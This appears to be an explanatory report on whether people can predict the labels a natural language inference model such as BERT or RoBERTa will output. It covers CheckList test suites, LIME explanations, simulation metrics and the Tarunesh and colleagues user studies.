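# How well people can predict a natural language inference model, and how this is measured

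## What it means to predict an inference model

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of working out what one sentence implies about another. An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels. If the premise is true, *entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true, *contradiction* means that it must be false, and *neutral* means that it could be either. Computer scientists use the task mainly to measure how well software handles meaning. Some have also used it to study whether people who have learned something about a model's behavior can predict the label it will output for a new pair of sentences, even when that label is wrong.

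### The task and the models

In *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) generated test items by filling slots in sentence patterns with names, jobs and countries. Three of their items are simple examples of the labels.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin is a politician and Steve is too. | Steve is a politician. | Entailment |
| Helen and Barbara are from Canada and Brazil respectively. | Helen is from Brazil. | Contradiction |
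| Ann or Barbara is optimistic. | Ann is optimistic. | Neutral |

The neutral item takes a moment's thought. Its premise is true even if Barbara alone is optimistic, so it settles nothing about Ann.

The *true label* of an item is the one that human annotators consider correct. For ordinary prose, this is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, the dataset used to train BERT and RoBERTa on the task. They showed crowdworkers a sentence from one of ten genres, such as fiction, telephone calls and government documents, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This produced 433,000 pairs, split about equally among the three labels. For the test items, four more workers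 labelled each pair, and the majority of the five votes became the true label. All five agreed on only 58% of the pairs. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the majority chose neutral, but one annotator chose entailment. A model that outputs entailment there counts as wrong, even though that annotator's reading is reasonable.

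In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network in two stages. First, they hid some of the words in text from books and English Wikipedia and trained the network to recover them from the words on either side. They also trained it to classify whether one passage followed another in the original text. Neither task uses NLI labels. In the second stage, called *fine-tuning*, they added a single output layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a sentence pair into one score per label, and continued training on labelled pairs. Fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the network, all 110 million of them in the smaller version of BERT.

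*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but trained it for longer, in bigger batches, on more than 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and without the exercise on consecutive passages. Tarunesh and colleagues compared the smaller version of BERT with the larger version of RoBERTa, so the two models differ in size as well as training. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT correctly labels 84.5% of the dataset's test items and RoBERTa 90.2%.

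### Right, humanlike or foreseeable

Those percentages measure how often each model is right, but not whether it reasons as people do or whether a person can predict its answers.

A reader given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" works out who paid whom and concludes that the premise entails the hypothesis. A model can reach the same answer with the much cruder rule of predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it, so training does little to discourage the rule. Other shortcuts do not need the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only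 the hypothesis, and it labelled about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 36% for always choosing the most common label. High accuracy on this kind of data is therefore weak evidence of humanlike reasoning.

Predictability is a separate matter again. Consider this pair:

- Premise: The judge called the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer called the judge.

McCoy and colleagues generated a thousand items on this pattern, and BERT's accuracy on them was 0%. They scored answers only as entailment or not entailment, so BERT must have labelled every item an entailment. Anyone who knows the word-overlap rule can predict all of these wrong answers.

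Another item has the premise "Mary and David are from Canada and Australia respectively" and the hypothesis "Mary is from Canada". Tarunesh and colleagues found that BERT correctly output entailment for 57.1% of the items on this pattern. BERT is more accurate here than on the previous item, but its output is harder to predict. An observer who doesn't know what determines BERT's output on each item can do no better than guess entailment every time, and that guess is wrong for about 43% of items.

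### Why anticipation matters

Tarunesh and colleagues justify their interest in prediction by appeal to trust, using the account of trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020). On that account, a person trusts a model with respect to a *contract*, which is a stated thing the person counts on it to do, such as scoring credit applications correctly or treating applicants of different races alike. The person believes that the model can fulfil the contract and accepts exposure to harm if it does not. The purpose of trust is to anticipate, under risk, that the contract will hold.

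Trust is *warranted*, in their terms, when the model's real capability causes it. The test is to intervene, actually or hypothetically, by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. Someone who trusts a model because its interface looks expensive would still trust it after it got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

Jacovi and colleagues give an example that fits the judge-and-lawyer items well. Suppose a model sorts inputs into two classes and is right half the time, which is no better than chance, but its errors fall mostly on one recognisable kind of input. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, a person can rely on the model for other kinds of input, even though its accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trusting a model's correctness means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, rather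 than believing that it scores highly.

Jacovi and colleagues treat anticipation as the goal of trust. Tarunesh and colleagues read them slightly differently, as making it a prerequisite. People can trust a model they can't predict, and if that trust is warranted, the model does behave as they expect. Predicting a model well doesn't show that it is trustworthy, because a person may be relying on a cue that is unrelated to trustworthiness and will be missing in the next situation, so Jacovi and colleagues call it dangerous to rely on prediction tests alone. They also point out that nobody is harmed when an NLI model mislabels a pair of sentences, and by their definition there is no trust without risk. An NLI experiment can therefore measure whether people anticipate a model, but finding out whether they trust it would take a different experiment.

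Being able to predict a machine matters for teamwork as well as for trust. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed the literature for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Drawing on studies of teamwork, they list predictability among the requirements for a machine that works alongside people, because team members coordinate by predicting one another. They add that prediction tasks, combined with interviews afterwards, can help researchers study a person's *mental model* of an AI system, meaning how the person thinks it works.

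### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model *simulatable* when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They measure this with two kinds of test, both of which go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and must name the model's output, "regardless of the true output". A participant who gives the logically correct label for the judge-and-lawyer pair fails the simulation, because the model outputs a different label.

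In *counterfactual simulation*, a person starts with an input for which they already know the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking the person how to change the input so that the model produces a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal instead had an experimenter edit the input and asked the person to predict the model's output for the edited version, because predictions are easier to collect in quantity than creative edits. This report uses the term in Hase and Bansal's sense.

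An item from Tarunesh and colleagues illustrates such a test. The premise is "Margaret and Robert are from America and Russia respectively". Suppose a model has correctly labelled the hypothesis "Margaret is from Russia" a contradiction, and the experimenter then changes the hypothesis to "Margaret is not from Russia". The true label becomes entailment. A participant who expects the model to follow the logic will predict entailment and be wrong, since BERT and RoBERTa never output entailment on items of this edited form. Tarunesh and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards contradiction when "not" is added to the hypothesis. An explanation that drew the participant's attention to this tendency would have helped them predict the model's label.

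To find out whether an explanation does earn its keep, an experimenter needs a comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets one out in symbols. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's output for it, *x*′ the edited input and *e* the explanation. The person, or whatever else makes the prediction, is a function *P* that runs twice:

$$\hat{y}'_{1} = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}'_{2} = P(x, y, e, x').$$

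If the second set of predictions matches the model more often than the first, the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same two-phase design, which researchers first developed for an earlier generation of models, to language models.

### Summaries and local explanations

A participant can learn two kinds of information about the model before predicting, which correspond to Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction between global and local interpretability. A *behavioural summary* is global. It is a table of how often the model is right on each kind of test item. For example, RoBERTa correctly labels nearly all of Tarunesh and colleagues' items on syntax, but only 36% of their items on spatial relations. The table covers every kind of item but does not explain any particular answer. A *local explanation* gives information about why the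 model produced one particular answer, and the participant must generalise from it to other items.

The local explanation in the BERT and RoBERTa experiment comes from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It deletes words from the input, records how the output changes, and scores each word's influence.

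Suppose a model labels the premise "Ann danced" and the hypothesis "Nobody moved" a contradiction, with probability 0.95. (The probabilities in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) LIME represents the pair as 1111, with a 1 for each word present, and then proceeds as follows.

1. It deletes words at random. Both the number of words that survive and the choice of them are random, and each deleted word turns its one into a zero.
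2. It runs the model on every shortened pair and records the probability of contradiction.
3. It weights each shortened pair by its closeness to the original, so that a pair with one word missing counts for more than a pair with three words missing.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, using only a few words.
5. The words that remain in the linear model are the explanation, and an interface can highlight them in the text.

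Six of the samples might look like this.

| Premise / hypothesis after deletion | Probability of contradiction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann danced / Nobody moved | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| danced / Nobody moved | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Ann / Nobody moved | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Ann danced / moved | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Ann danced / Nobody | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Ann / moved | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights come from the formula

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

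where *z* is the shortened input, *D* is its distance from the original *x* (for text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the cosine distance) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away. The table uses σ = 0.25.

In this simple case, a linear model reproduces every row exactly. It starts from 0.10 and adds 0.05 if "Ann" is present, 0.15 for "danced", 0.55 for "Nobody" and 0.10 for "moved". If the explanation is limited to two words, LIME keeps "Nobody" and "danced" and refits their weights. A real model is not additive, so the fit is only approximate and LIME needs far more than six samples. Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 samples in one of their timings.

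In general, LIME looks for the explanation ξ(*x*) that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's probability for the label, *z*′ is the string of ones and zeros for the shortened input, and *G* is the family of linear models. The sum penalises a linear model *g* for differing from *f*, mainly near the original input. Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. For text, it is zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly is impractical, so LIME first selects *K* words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then computes their weights by least squares.

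Two properties of LIME matter to anyone predicting a model from its highlights. It explains each label separately, so the words that favour contradiction need not be the words that count against neutral. It also deletes words at random, so a second run can produce somewhat different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

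For NLI, the bigger problem is that a list of scored words can't represent word order or how a word in the premise pairs with a word in the hypothesis. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. In the earlier example of the judge who called the lawyer, highlights on "judge" and "lawyer" would fit both a model that tracks who called whom and one that only checks for shared words, even though the two give opposite answers to the item.

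### Prediction accuracy and agreement

Suppose that a test has *n* items. Write *m*ᵢ for the model's label on item *i* and *h*ₚᵢ for the label that participant *p* predicts. The participant's *prediction accuracy* is the share of items on which the two coincide:

$$A_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[h_{pi} = m_i\right].$$

The symbol **1** is one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The formula does not use the true label. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses nearly the same fraction for language models and calls it simulation precision, but counts only items for which the explanation implies an answer.

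*Inter-participant agreement* compares two people with each other and leaves the model out:

$$G_{pq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[h_{pi} = h_{qi}\right].$$

With more than two participants, the experimenter averages this over all pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs.

A participant who picks among the three labels with equal probability has an expected accuracy of one in three, whatever labels the model outputs. On a test of 125 items, the length that Tarunesh and colleagues used, that is about 42 correct predictions. Two such participants also agree with each other on one item in three, on average. This baseline for agreement is less reliable than the one for accuracy, because people who know nothing about the model may still favor the same label. If two participants independently answer contradiction 60% of the time and each of the other labels 20% of the time, their expected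 agreement is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% of items.

A small invented example shows the two measures at work.

| Item | True label | Model | Participant P | Participant Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| 2 | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment | Entailment |
| 3 | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| 4 | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
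| 5 | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral | Neutral |

P matches the model on items 1 and 3, an accuracy of 40%. Q matches it on items 1, 3 and 4, an accuracy of 60%. P and Q agree with each other on every item except the fourth, so their agreement rate is 80%. P gave the true label every time, so P's score as a predictor equals the model's own accuracy on these five items.

Tarunesh and colleagues recorded both measures because models of this kind have their own biases, and nobody knows whether they reason as people do. Agreement shows whether participants formed the same idea of the model from what they saw, and accuracy shows whether that idea is right. Two people who both predict the model well must largely agree. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, they agree on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the items, so two people at 90% agree on at least 80%. But people can agree without being accurate.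 Two careful readers who expect BERT to respect grammar would both predict neutral for every item like the one about the judge and the lawyer, and they would be wrong every time.

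## Predicting from tables of accuracy

Tarunesh and colleagues hypothesised that a summary of a model's behaviour would give people a general sense of the model and let them anticipate its answers. Someone who knows which kinds of sentence BERT gets wrong, for example, should predict it better than someone who only assumes it follows grammar. They built a large test suite to produce the summary, then tried it on four students. The suite revealed a good deal about BERT and RoBERTa but helped the students very little.

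### The CheckList method

The suite follows CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering. (Ribeiro had earlier led the work on LIME.) Their complaint about ordinary benchmarks is that the test data share the biases of the training data, and that a single accuracy figure doesn't show where a model fails. CheckList treats the model as a black box and arranges its tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation or the order of events, and each column is a type of test:

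- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple items with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the model's output stays the same.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should push the output one way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive.

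Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial software that classifies text as positive or negative. Google's model passed every minimum functionality test on names but failed 76.4% of those on negation. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs.

That is good evidence that the method helps developers find faults, but it doesn't show that a person who reads the resulting table can predict what the model will do next. Tarunesh and colleagues set out to test this.

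### From template to test item

CheckList produces items in bulk from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots. This one tests negation:

- Premise: {NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}.
- Hypothesis: {NAME2} is a {PROFESSION}.
- True label: contradiction.

A program fills the slots from word lists. With "Janet", "Stephen" and "dancer", the premise becomes "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" and the hypothesis becomes "Stephen is a dancer". If the lists held 100 names and 16 professions, the template could yield 100 × 99 × 16 = 158,400 items, all with the same true label. Other templates need restrictions to keep the label correct. A template about who was born first needs two different years in the right order, and one that tests "he" and "she" needs a man's name and a woman's name.

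Tarunesh and colleagues wrote 194 templates by hand, covering 17 reasoning capabilities. They took most of the capabilities from an existing classification of NLI problems and added counting, presupposition and implicature. A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Sarah's brother is jolly" presupposes that Sarah has a brother. An *implicature* is something a speaker suggests without strictly saying it. For example, "Helen hired some of the teachers" suggests that Helen didn't hire all of them.

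They generated 1,000 items from each template, except for the eleven that need facts about the world, which had to be collected from elsewhere. They generated 100 items from each of those eleven, for a total of 184,100.

To check the labels, two annotators independently labelled five random items from every template, 970 in all. Their agreement, measured by the kappa statistic, was 0.81. Kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

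$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement were one in three, a kappa of 0.81 would mean that they chose the same label for about 87% of the items.

Implicature caused some of the trouble. The annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral on whether "Toothpaste and eyeliner lie on the table. Jane asked for the eyeliner" implies that Jane did not ask for the toothpaste. Tarunesh and colleagues handled some cases of this kind by including the same template twice with different labels, so no model could score 100% on both. In one template, "All of the balls are purple" contradicts "Some of the balls are purple", as it would in conversation. In the other, the label is neutral, as logic requires. BERT and RoBERTa both output contradiction every time, so each scores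 100% on the first template and 0% on the second.

### Accuracy on the suite

Both models do much worse on the suite than on the MultiNLI test set. The table gives their accuracy overall and on seven of the capabilities.

| Items | Templates | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI test set | – | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| Whole suite | 194 | 59.4% | 68.2% |
| Presupposition | 17 | 93% | 99% |
| Causal | 6 | 70% | 93% |
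| Negation | 7 | 67% | 67% |
| Spatial | 8 | 53% | 36% |
| World knowledge | 5 | 37% | 68% |
| Numerical | 12 | 31% | 53% |
| Implicature | 19 | 30% | 35% |

RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on most capabilities, level with it on negation and much less accurate on spatial relations. Each row is only an average over the templates that somebody happened to write, and some rows cover very few templates. BERT's higher score on spatial relations therefore may not mean that it is better than RoBERTa at reasoning about space in general.

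*LoNLI* (2023), a larger version of the suite, shows how much this matters. It has 363 templates and 363,000 items, sorted by the same number of capabilities as the smaller suite. On *LoNLI*, BERT's overall accuracy falls to 53.4% and RoBERTa's to 66.5%, so RoBERTa is still ahead. The release page for Microsoft's *LoNLI* files links them to the original paper, with a warning that the paper's online version is outdated.

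Accuracy in individual rows changed much more. With 30 spatial templates instead of 8, RoBERTa's accuracy on spatial relations is 54% and BERT's is 52%, so BERT no longer leads. The world-knowledge row shrank from five templates to two, and accuracy on it rose from 37% to 90% for BERT and from 68% to 99% for RoBERTa. The researchers retrained BERT for the larger suite, which may account for some of its change. RoBERTa's knowledge of geography did not improve between the two tests, so its accuracy rose because the questions were easier.

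Even within a row, templates that seem to test one skill can give opposite results. On the larger suite, RoBERTa is right on every item where the premise lists a parent's four children and the hypothesis is that the parent has "at least 4 children". It is right on 0.5% of items where the premise names four children as the parent's only ones and the hypothesis is that the parent has "exactly 4 children". A participant who reads that RoBERTa is fairly good with numbers would not predict this difference.

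### What an average hides

Four templates about years of birth make the problem plainer. The premise has the form "Grace was born in 2004 and Susan was born in 1998". The hypothesis says who was born first, using either "before" and "after" or "earlier than" and "later than". Tarunesh and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Wording of hypothesis | True label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
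| before / after | Entailment | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| before / after | Contradiction | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| earlier / later than | Entailment | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| earlier / later than | Contradiction | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Over the four templates, BERT's accuracy averages 47.9% and RoBERTa's 48.9%. Neither model is guessing, although both averages are close to what guessing would produce. RoBERTa's results are consistent with outputting entailment for nearly every item. BERT seems to output entailment for nearly every "earlier than" item and almost no "before" items, although the two wordings mean the same thing. Someone could predict nearly every answer from these patterns but very little from the averages alone.

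The table also doesn't always show which label the model will output. If accuracy is near 100%, the model almost always outputs the true label, but if it is near 0%, a participant can only rule the true label out, which leaves two others. In the birth-year example, the companion template shows which of the two is likely, but a participant would have to find that template and work this out.

Averages can also hide variation within a single template. Tarunesh and colleagues tested what affects BERT's answers on the "but not" template. They generated 100 items for each combination of profession and gender, changing only the names. The true label is always contradiction. Some of the results follow.

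| Profession | BERT's accuracy, men's names | BERT's accuracy, women's names |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0% | 1% |
| politician | 2% | 35% |
| accountant | 12% | 35% |
| author | 33% | 45% |
| singer | 49% | 77% |
| doctor | 80% | 77% |
| professor | 92% | 83% |

Whether Stephen is an engineer or a professor makes no difference to the logic of the sentence, but BERT is always wrong with one word and nearly always right with the other. The paper's main text describes the effect of gender as limited. This is true for most professions, but with 100 items in each cell, the gender gaps for politicians and singers are too large to be sampling noise.

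Across all sixteen professions in the full list, BERT's accuracy with men's names averages 24%, and no profession comes within eight points of that figure. Someone who knows only the average and has to predict whether BERT will output contradiction on a given item does best by always saying no, which is right for 76% of items. If they knew the accuracy for each profession, they could say yes for teachers, doctors and professors and no for the rest, and be right for 86%. A table with one number per template leaves out how accuracy varies with the profession named.

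Changing the adjective has the same effect. "Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer" entails that Nancy is poorer than Emily. BERT gets none of the items of this form with men's names right when the adjective is "big", 56% when it is "tall" and all of them when it is "creepy". The gender of the names makes almost no difference here.

Tarunesh and colleagues call a model "unsure" about a template when its accuracy is between 20% and 80%. BERT is unsure about 58 of the 194 templates (30%), and RoBERTa is unsure about 28 (14%). The word is a little misleading, since a model can score in this range by always being right about engineers and always being wrong about some other profession. Still, a template's average accuracy is a poor guide to its individual items in this range, and BERT has about twice as many of these templates as RoBERTa.

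Tarunesh and colleagues also did a more systematic analysis, fitting a linear regression that predicts accuracy from a template's slots, its label and twenty other common words. Slots for years had strongly negative coefficients, and slots for colours had strongly positive ones. The colour coefficients are positive because colour words occur mostly in templates about quantifiers, syntax and presupposition, on which the models tend to do well, not because they help a model reason. Slots for names had a more negative coefficient for BERT than for RoBERTa, which the researchers take as a sign that changing names affects BERT more.

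A stricter score can bring this variation into the open. Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023), in *SpaceNLI*, generated 32,000 items about spatial relations from 160 patterns, with 200 items for each. They then computed *pattern accuracy*, the share of patterns on which a model reaches some high threshold *t*:

$$PA_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_j \ge t\right],$$

where *N* is the number of patterns and *a*ⱼ is the model's accuracy on pattern *j*. One version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, had the best ordinary accuracy of the models listed, at 66.5%. At a threshold of 95% it passed only 44.4% of the patterns and came third. A model called ALBERT, with an ordinary accuracy of 57.8%, passed 48.1% and came first.

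Pattern accuracy is a better measure of whether a model has mastered a kind of inference, but it is flawed as a guide to predicting the model. It treats a pattern the model always gets wrong the same as one it gets right half the time, even though an observer can learn to predict errors that never vary, such as those on the birth-year templates. Counting the templates in the middle range avoids this problem because it separates templates with very high or very low accuracy from the rest.

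### Betting on unseen templates

In their first pilot study, Tarunesh and colleagues asked whether people could use a behavioural summary to predict how BERT would perform on templates they had not seen. The participants were four final-year computer science students who had done some projects on language processing. They answered through a Google Form.

The students predicted BERT's accuracy on each of 25 templates, rather than its labels. For each template, they spread five points over five accuracy bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and their score was the number of points they had put on the correct bin. If BERT's accuracy on a template is 50%, a student who puts three points on the 40–60% bin and two on the 60–80% bin scores three. A student who puts one point on every bin always scores one. Putting all five points on a random bin also scores one on average, since the chance of picking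 the correct bin is 20%.

The pilot had three stages, with more detail in each:

1. The students saw only how accurate the model was on each of the three NLI labels.
2. They saw its accuracy on every remaining template in the suite, which was still at about 100 templates.
3. They saw 30 related templates that the researchers had picked out, each with a short description.

The next table shows each student's average points per template. In brackets is the number of templates, out of 25, where the student's highest bet was on the right bin.

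| Student | Accuracy per label | Accuracy per template | 30 related templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.40 (7) | 1.08 (6) | 1.00 (4) |
| P2 | 0.84 (3) | 0.96 (3) | 0.88 (3) |
| P3 | 1.16 (6) | 1.68 (10) | 1.64 (10) |
| P4 | 1.36 (8) | 1.40 (7) | 1.36 (6) |
| Average | 1.19 (6.0) | 1.28 (6.5) | 1.22 (5.75) |

The students' average accuracy barely changed. Their top choices were right 24%, 26% and 23% of the time, against 20% for a random choice. P1 got worse with each addition. P3 improved and got ten out of 25 right, and guessing would produce a score at least that high only about 2% of the time. But the table holds twelve scores, and if all of them came from independent guessing, the chance of at least one that high would be nearly one in five. P3 may have found something useful in the template accuracies, but four students are too few to tell.

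Agreement between the students followed a different pattern. Tarunesh and colleagues compared them in two pairs. P3 and P4 placed their highest bets on the same bin for 8 templates in the first stage, 18 in the second and 15 in the third. P1 and P2 did so for 13, 13 and 15. Two people choosing at random would agree on about five.

So the detailed table gave P3 and P4 a more similar but largely wrong picture of BERT. In the second stage, P4's top choice was right for only seven templates, so at least 11 of the 18 top choices the two shared must have been wrong. In the last stage, at least 12 of the 15 that P1 and P2 shared must have been wrong.

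### Why the summary failed

Tarunesh and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Template-by-template accuracies put a heavy mental load on participants, and the accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing which words fill the slots, because BERT is so inconsistent within templates. Both reasons seem right, but the numbers in their own suite suggest that even a participant with unlimited patience would still have to guess which of the listed templates BERT treats similarly to the new one.

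Predictions from a table of accuracy can be badly wrong because people judge similarity by meaning, while BERT's errors follow something else. In the birth-year templates, BERT is right on 93% of the items with "earlier than" but only 2.7% of the items in the matching template with "before". A participant who had seen only the first figure would sensibly put all five points on the top bin for "before", but the correct bin is the bottom one.

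The choice of test templates may have lowered students' scores further. In the full suite, about 70% of BERT's templates fall in the top or bottom accuracy bin, so a student who studied the table might reasonably have favoured those two. But the researchers chose the 25 test templates to balance the levels of accuracy. If the balance was even, 15 of the 25 were in the three middle bins, and a student who had correctly learned the overall pattern would have lost points by relying on it.

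Summaries of a model's performance can still help people. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports user studies with 225 participants on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Participants were given descriptions of how the AI system performed on subgroups of cases. These descriptions could improve the combined accuracy of the person and the system, partly by helping people notice the system's failures and partly by leading them to rely on it where it did well.

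People had to use the summaries differently in the two tasks. A statement that a system often fails on a certain group of images applies directly to any image a person can recognise as belonging to the group, and the person only has to decide whether to accept the system's answer. The students in the pilot had to extrapolate from the templates in the table to templates that were not in it, and then give a numerical estimate. Cabrera and colleagues also measured the quality of joint decisions, which can improve even if nobody can predict the system's output. Their result suggests that the pilot failed at least as much because of how the students had to use the summary as because of a problem with summaries in general.

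### From templates to examples

For the second pilot, Tarunesh and colleagues replaced the form with a web page that showed the input, the explanation and the question in separate boxes. They also dropped the tables for the whole suite and instead gave each question its own local information, in one of three versions. All scores are averages out of 25.

| Question | Explanation | Correct | Agreement |
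|---|---|---|---|
| Which accuracy bin is this template in? | Three related templates, with five highlighted examples | 14.5 | 15 |
| Which accuracy bin is this template in? | Five nearest-neighbour examples, highlighted | 17 | 19 |
| Which label will the model output for these examples? | Five nearest-neighbour examples, highlighted | 22 | 20 |

The highlights came from LIME and marked the three most influential words in the premise and in the hypothesis. The researchers chose the related templates by hand. They searched the suite for the nearest-neighbour examples, the items whose internal representations in the model are closest to that of the test item.

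Tarunesh and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved as they moved towards examples in both questions and explanations. The scores did rise, but only the step from the first version to the second is a fair comparison, because it changed the explanation and kept the question the same. The score rose by 2.5 in that step. With four participants and 25 templates, that is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could easily produce it.

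The larger rise, from 17 to 22, came when the question changed from an accuracy bin to a label, while the explanation still consisted of examples. The new question was easier partly because it had three possible answers instead of five, so random guessing would score 8.3 out of 25 instead of 5. Participants could also use their own understanding of the sentences. If BERT is right on about half of the test items, a person who ignores the explanation and gives the true label will score about 12.5. This wouldn't work for accuracy bins, because a person can know that an item is a contradiction without knowing how often BERT gets that kind of item right. The rise to 22 therefore can't be credited to the explanation.

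In the last version, participants predicted labels for five examples from each of 25 templates, which would make 125 predictions, but the paper reports the result out of 25 without explaining the conversion.

The paper doesn't discuss the biggest improvement. In the first pilot, the students' top choices were right for about six templates out of 25. In the first version of the second pilot, which asked the same kind of question and still used template-based explanations, the score was 14.5. In that version, each question came with three templates that a researcher had judged useful for it, along with concrete examples from them. In the last stage of the first pilot, the students had 30 related templates but had to match them to the questions themselves. The improvement is consistent with the idea that finding the relevant comparison is the hard part, but the pilots can't confirm this because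 the interface, the examples and the highlights all changed at the same time. A researcher who already knows BERT's accuracy on a template may also pick comparisons that give the answer away.

The researchers did not repeat the human experiments when they enlarged the suite to 363 templates. In their account of the larger suite, they report the same scores for both pilots and the main experiment, and note that the participants had worked with a subset of the templates.

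For the main experiment, Tarunesh and colleagues dropped the accuracy tables. They showed participants similar examples as the explanation and asked them to predict only labels. Ten new participants, all trained in solving linguistic puzzles, correctly predicted only about half of BERT's labels, compared with 22 out of 25 (88%) in the pilot.

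## Predicting from similar examples and highlighted words

In their main experiment, Tarunesh and colleagues tested whether people can learn a model's tendencies from a few of its answers, and whether some models are easier to learn than others.

### Ten puzzle solvers and an unnamed system

All ten participants had taken part in the International Linguistics Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. A typical problem gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants have to work out enough of the grammar to translate more. Predicting an NLI model from a handful of its answers is a very similar task. Contestants have practice in reading sentences closely, guessing a rule from very few examples and dropping it when another example contradicts it. If they can't work out how a model behaves, the reason is probably not a lack of linguistic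 skill.

The same training makes them unrepresentative of most people who use language software. An office worker who relies on a program to sort complaints won't treat each sentence as a puzzle, and would probably predict the program less well. An engineer who has read about the word-overlap rule might do better, because they would have some idea of which mistakes to look for. The scores of ten Olympiad participants don't show how well either would do.

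The participants knew the model only as "System X", so they couldn't use anything they had heard about BERT or RoBERTa. In each stage of the experiment, a participant predicted System X's label for five items from each of 25 templates. Each person therefore made 125 predictions per stage, and the group made 1,250.

### What was on the screen

The screen showed the test items on one side and five nearest-neighbour examples on the other. Each example had the label that the model had output for it, whether right or wrong. As in the second pilot, LIME highlighted the three most influential words in the premise and in the hypothesis.

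Suppose the test item has the premise "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" and the hypothesis "Stephen is a dancer". Three of the neighbours might look like this. (The sentences, highlights and answers are invented.)

| Premise | Hypothesis | System X's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** is a **poet**, but **Henry** isn't. | **Henry** **is** a **poet**. | Entailment |
| **Ruth**, not **Frank**, is a **singer**. | **Frank** **is** a **singer**. | Entailment |
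| **Neither** Paul **nor** Diane is a **lawyer**. | **Diane** **is** a **lawyer**. | Contradiction |

All three hypotheses contradict their premises, but System X gets only the last one right. The answers alone don't explain why, but the highlights suggest that "neither" and "nor" influenced the model, while "isn't" and "not" had less effect than the names and jobs around them. A participant who accepts this will expect "but not" to have little effect as well, and will predict entailment for the test item.

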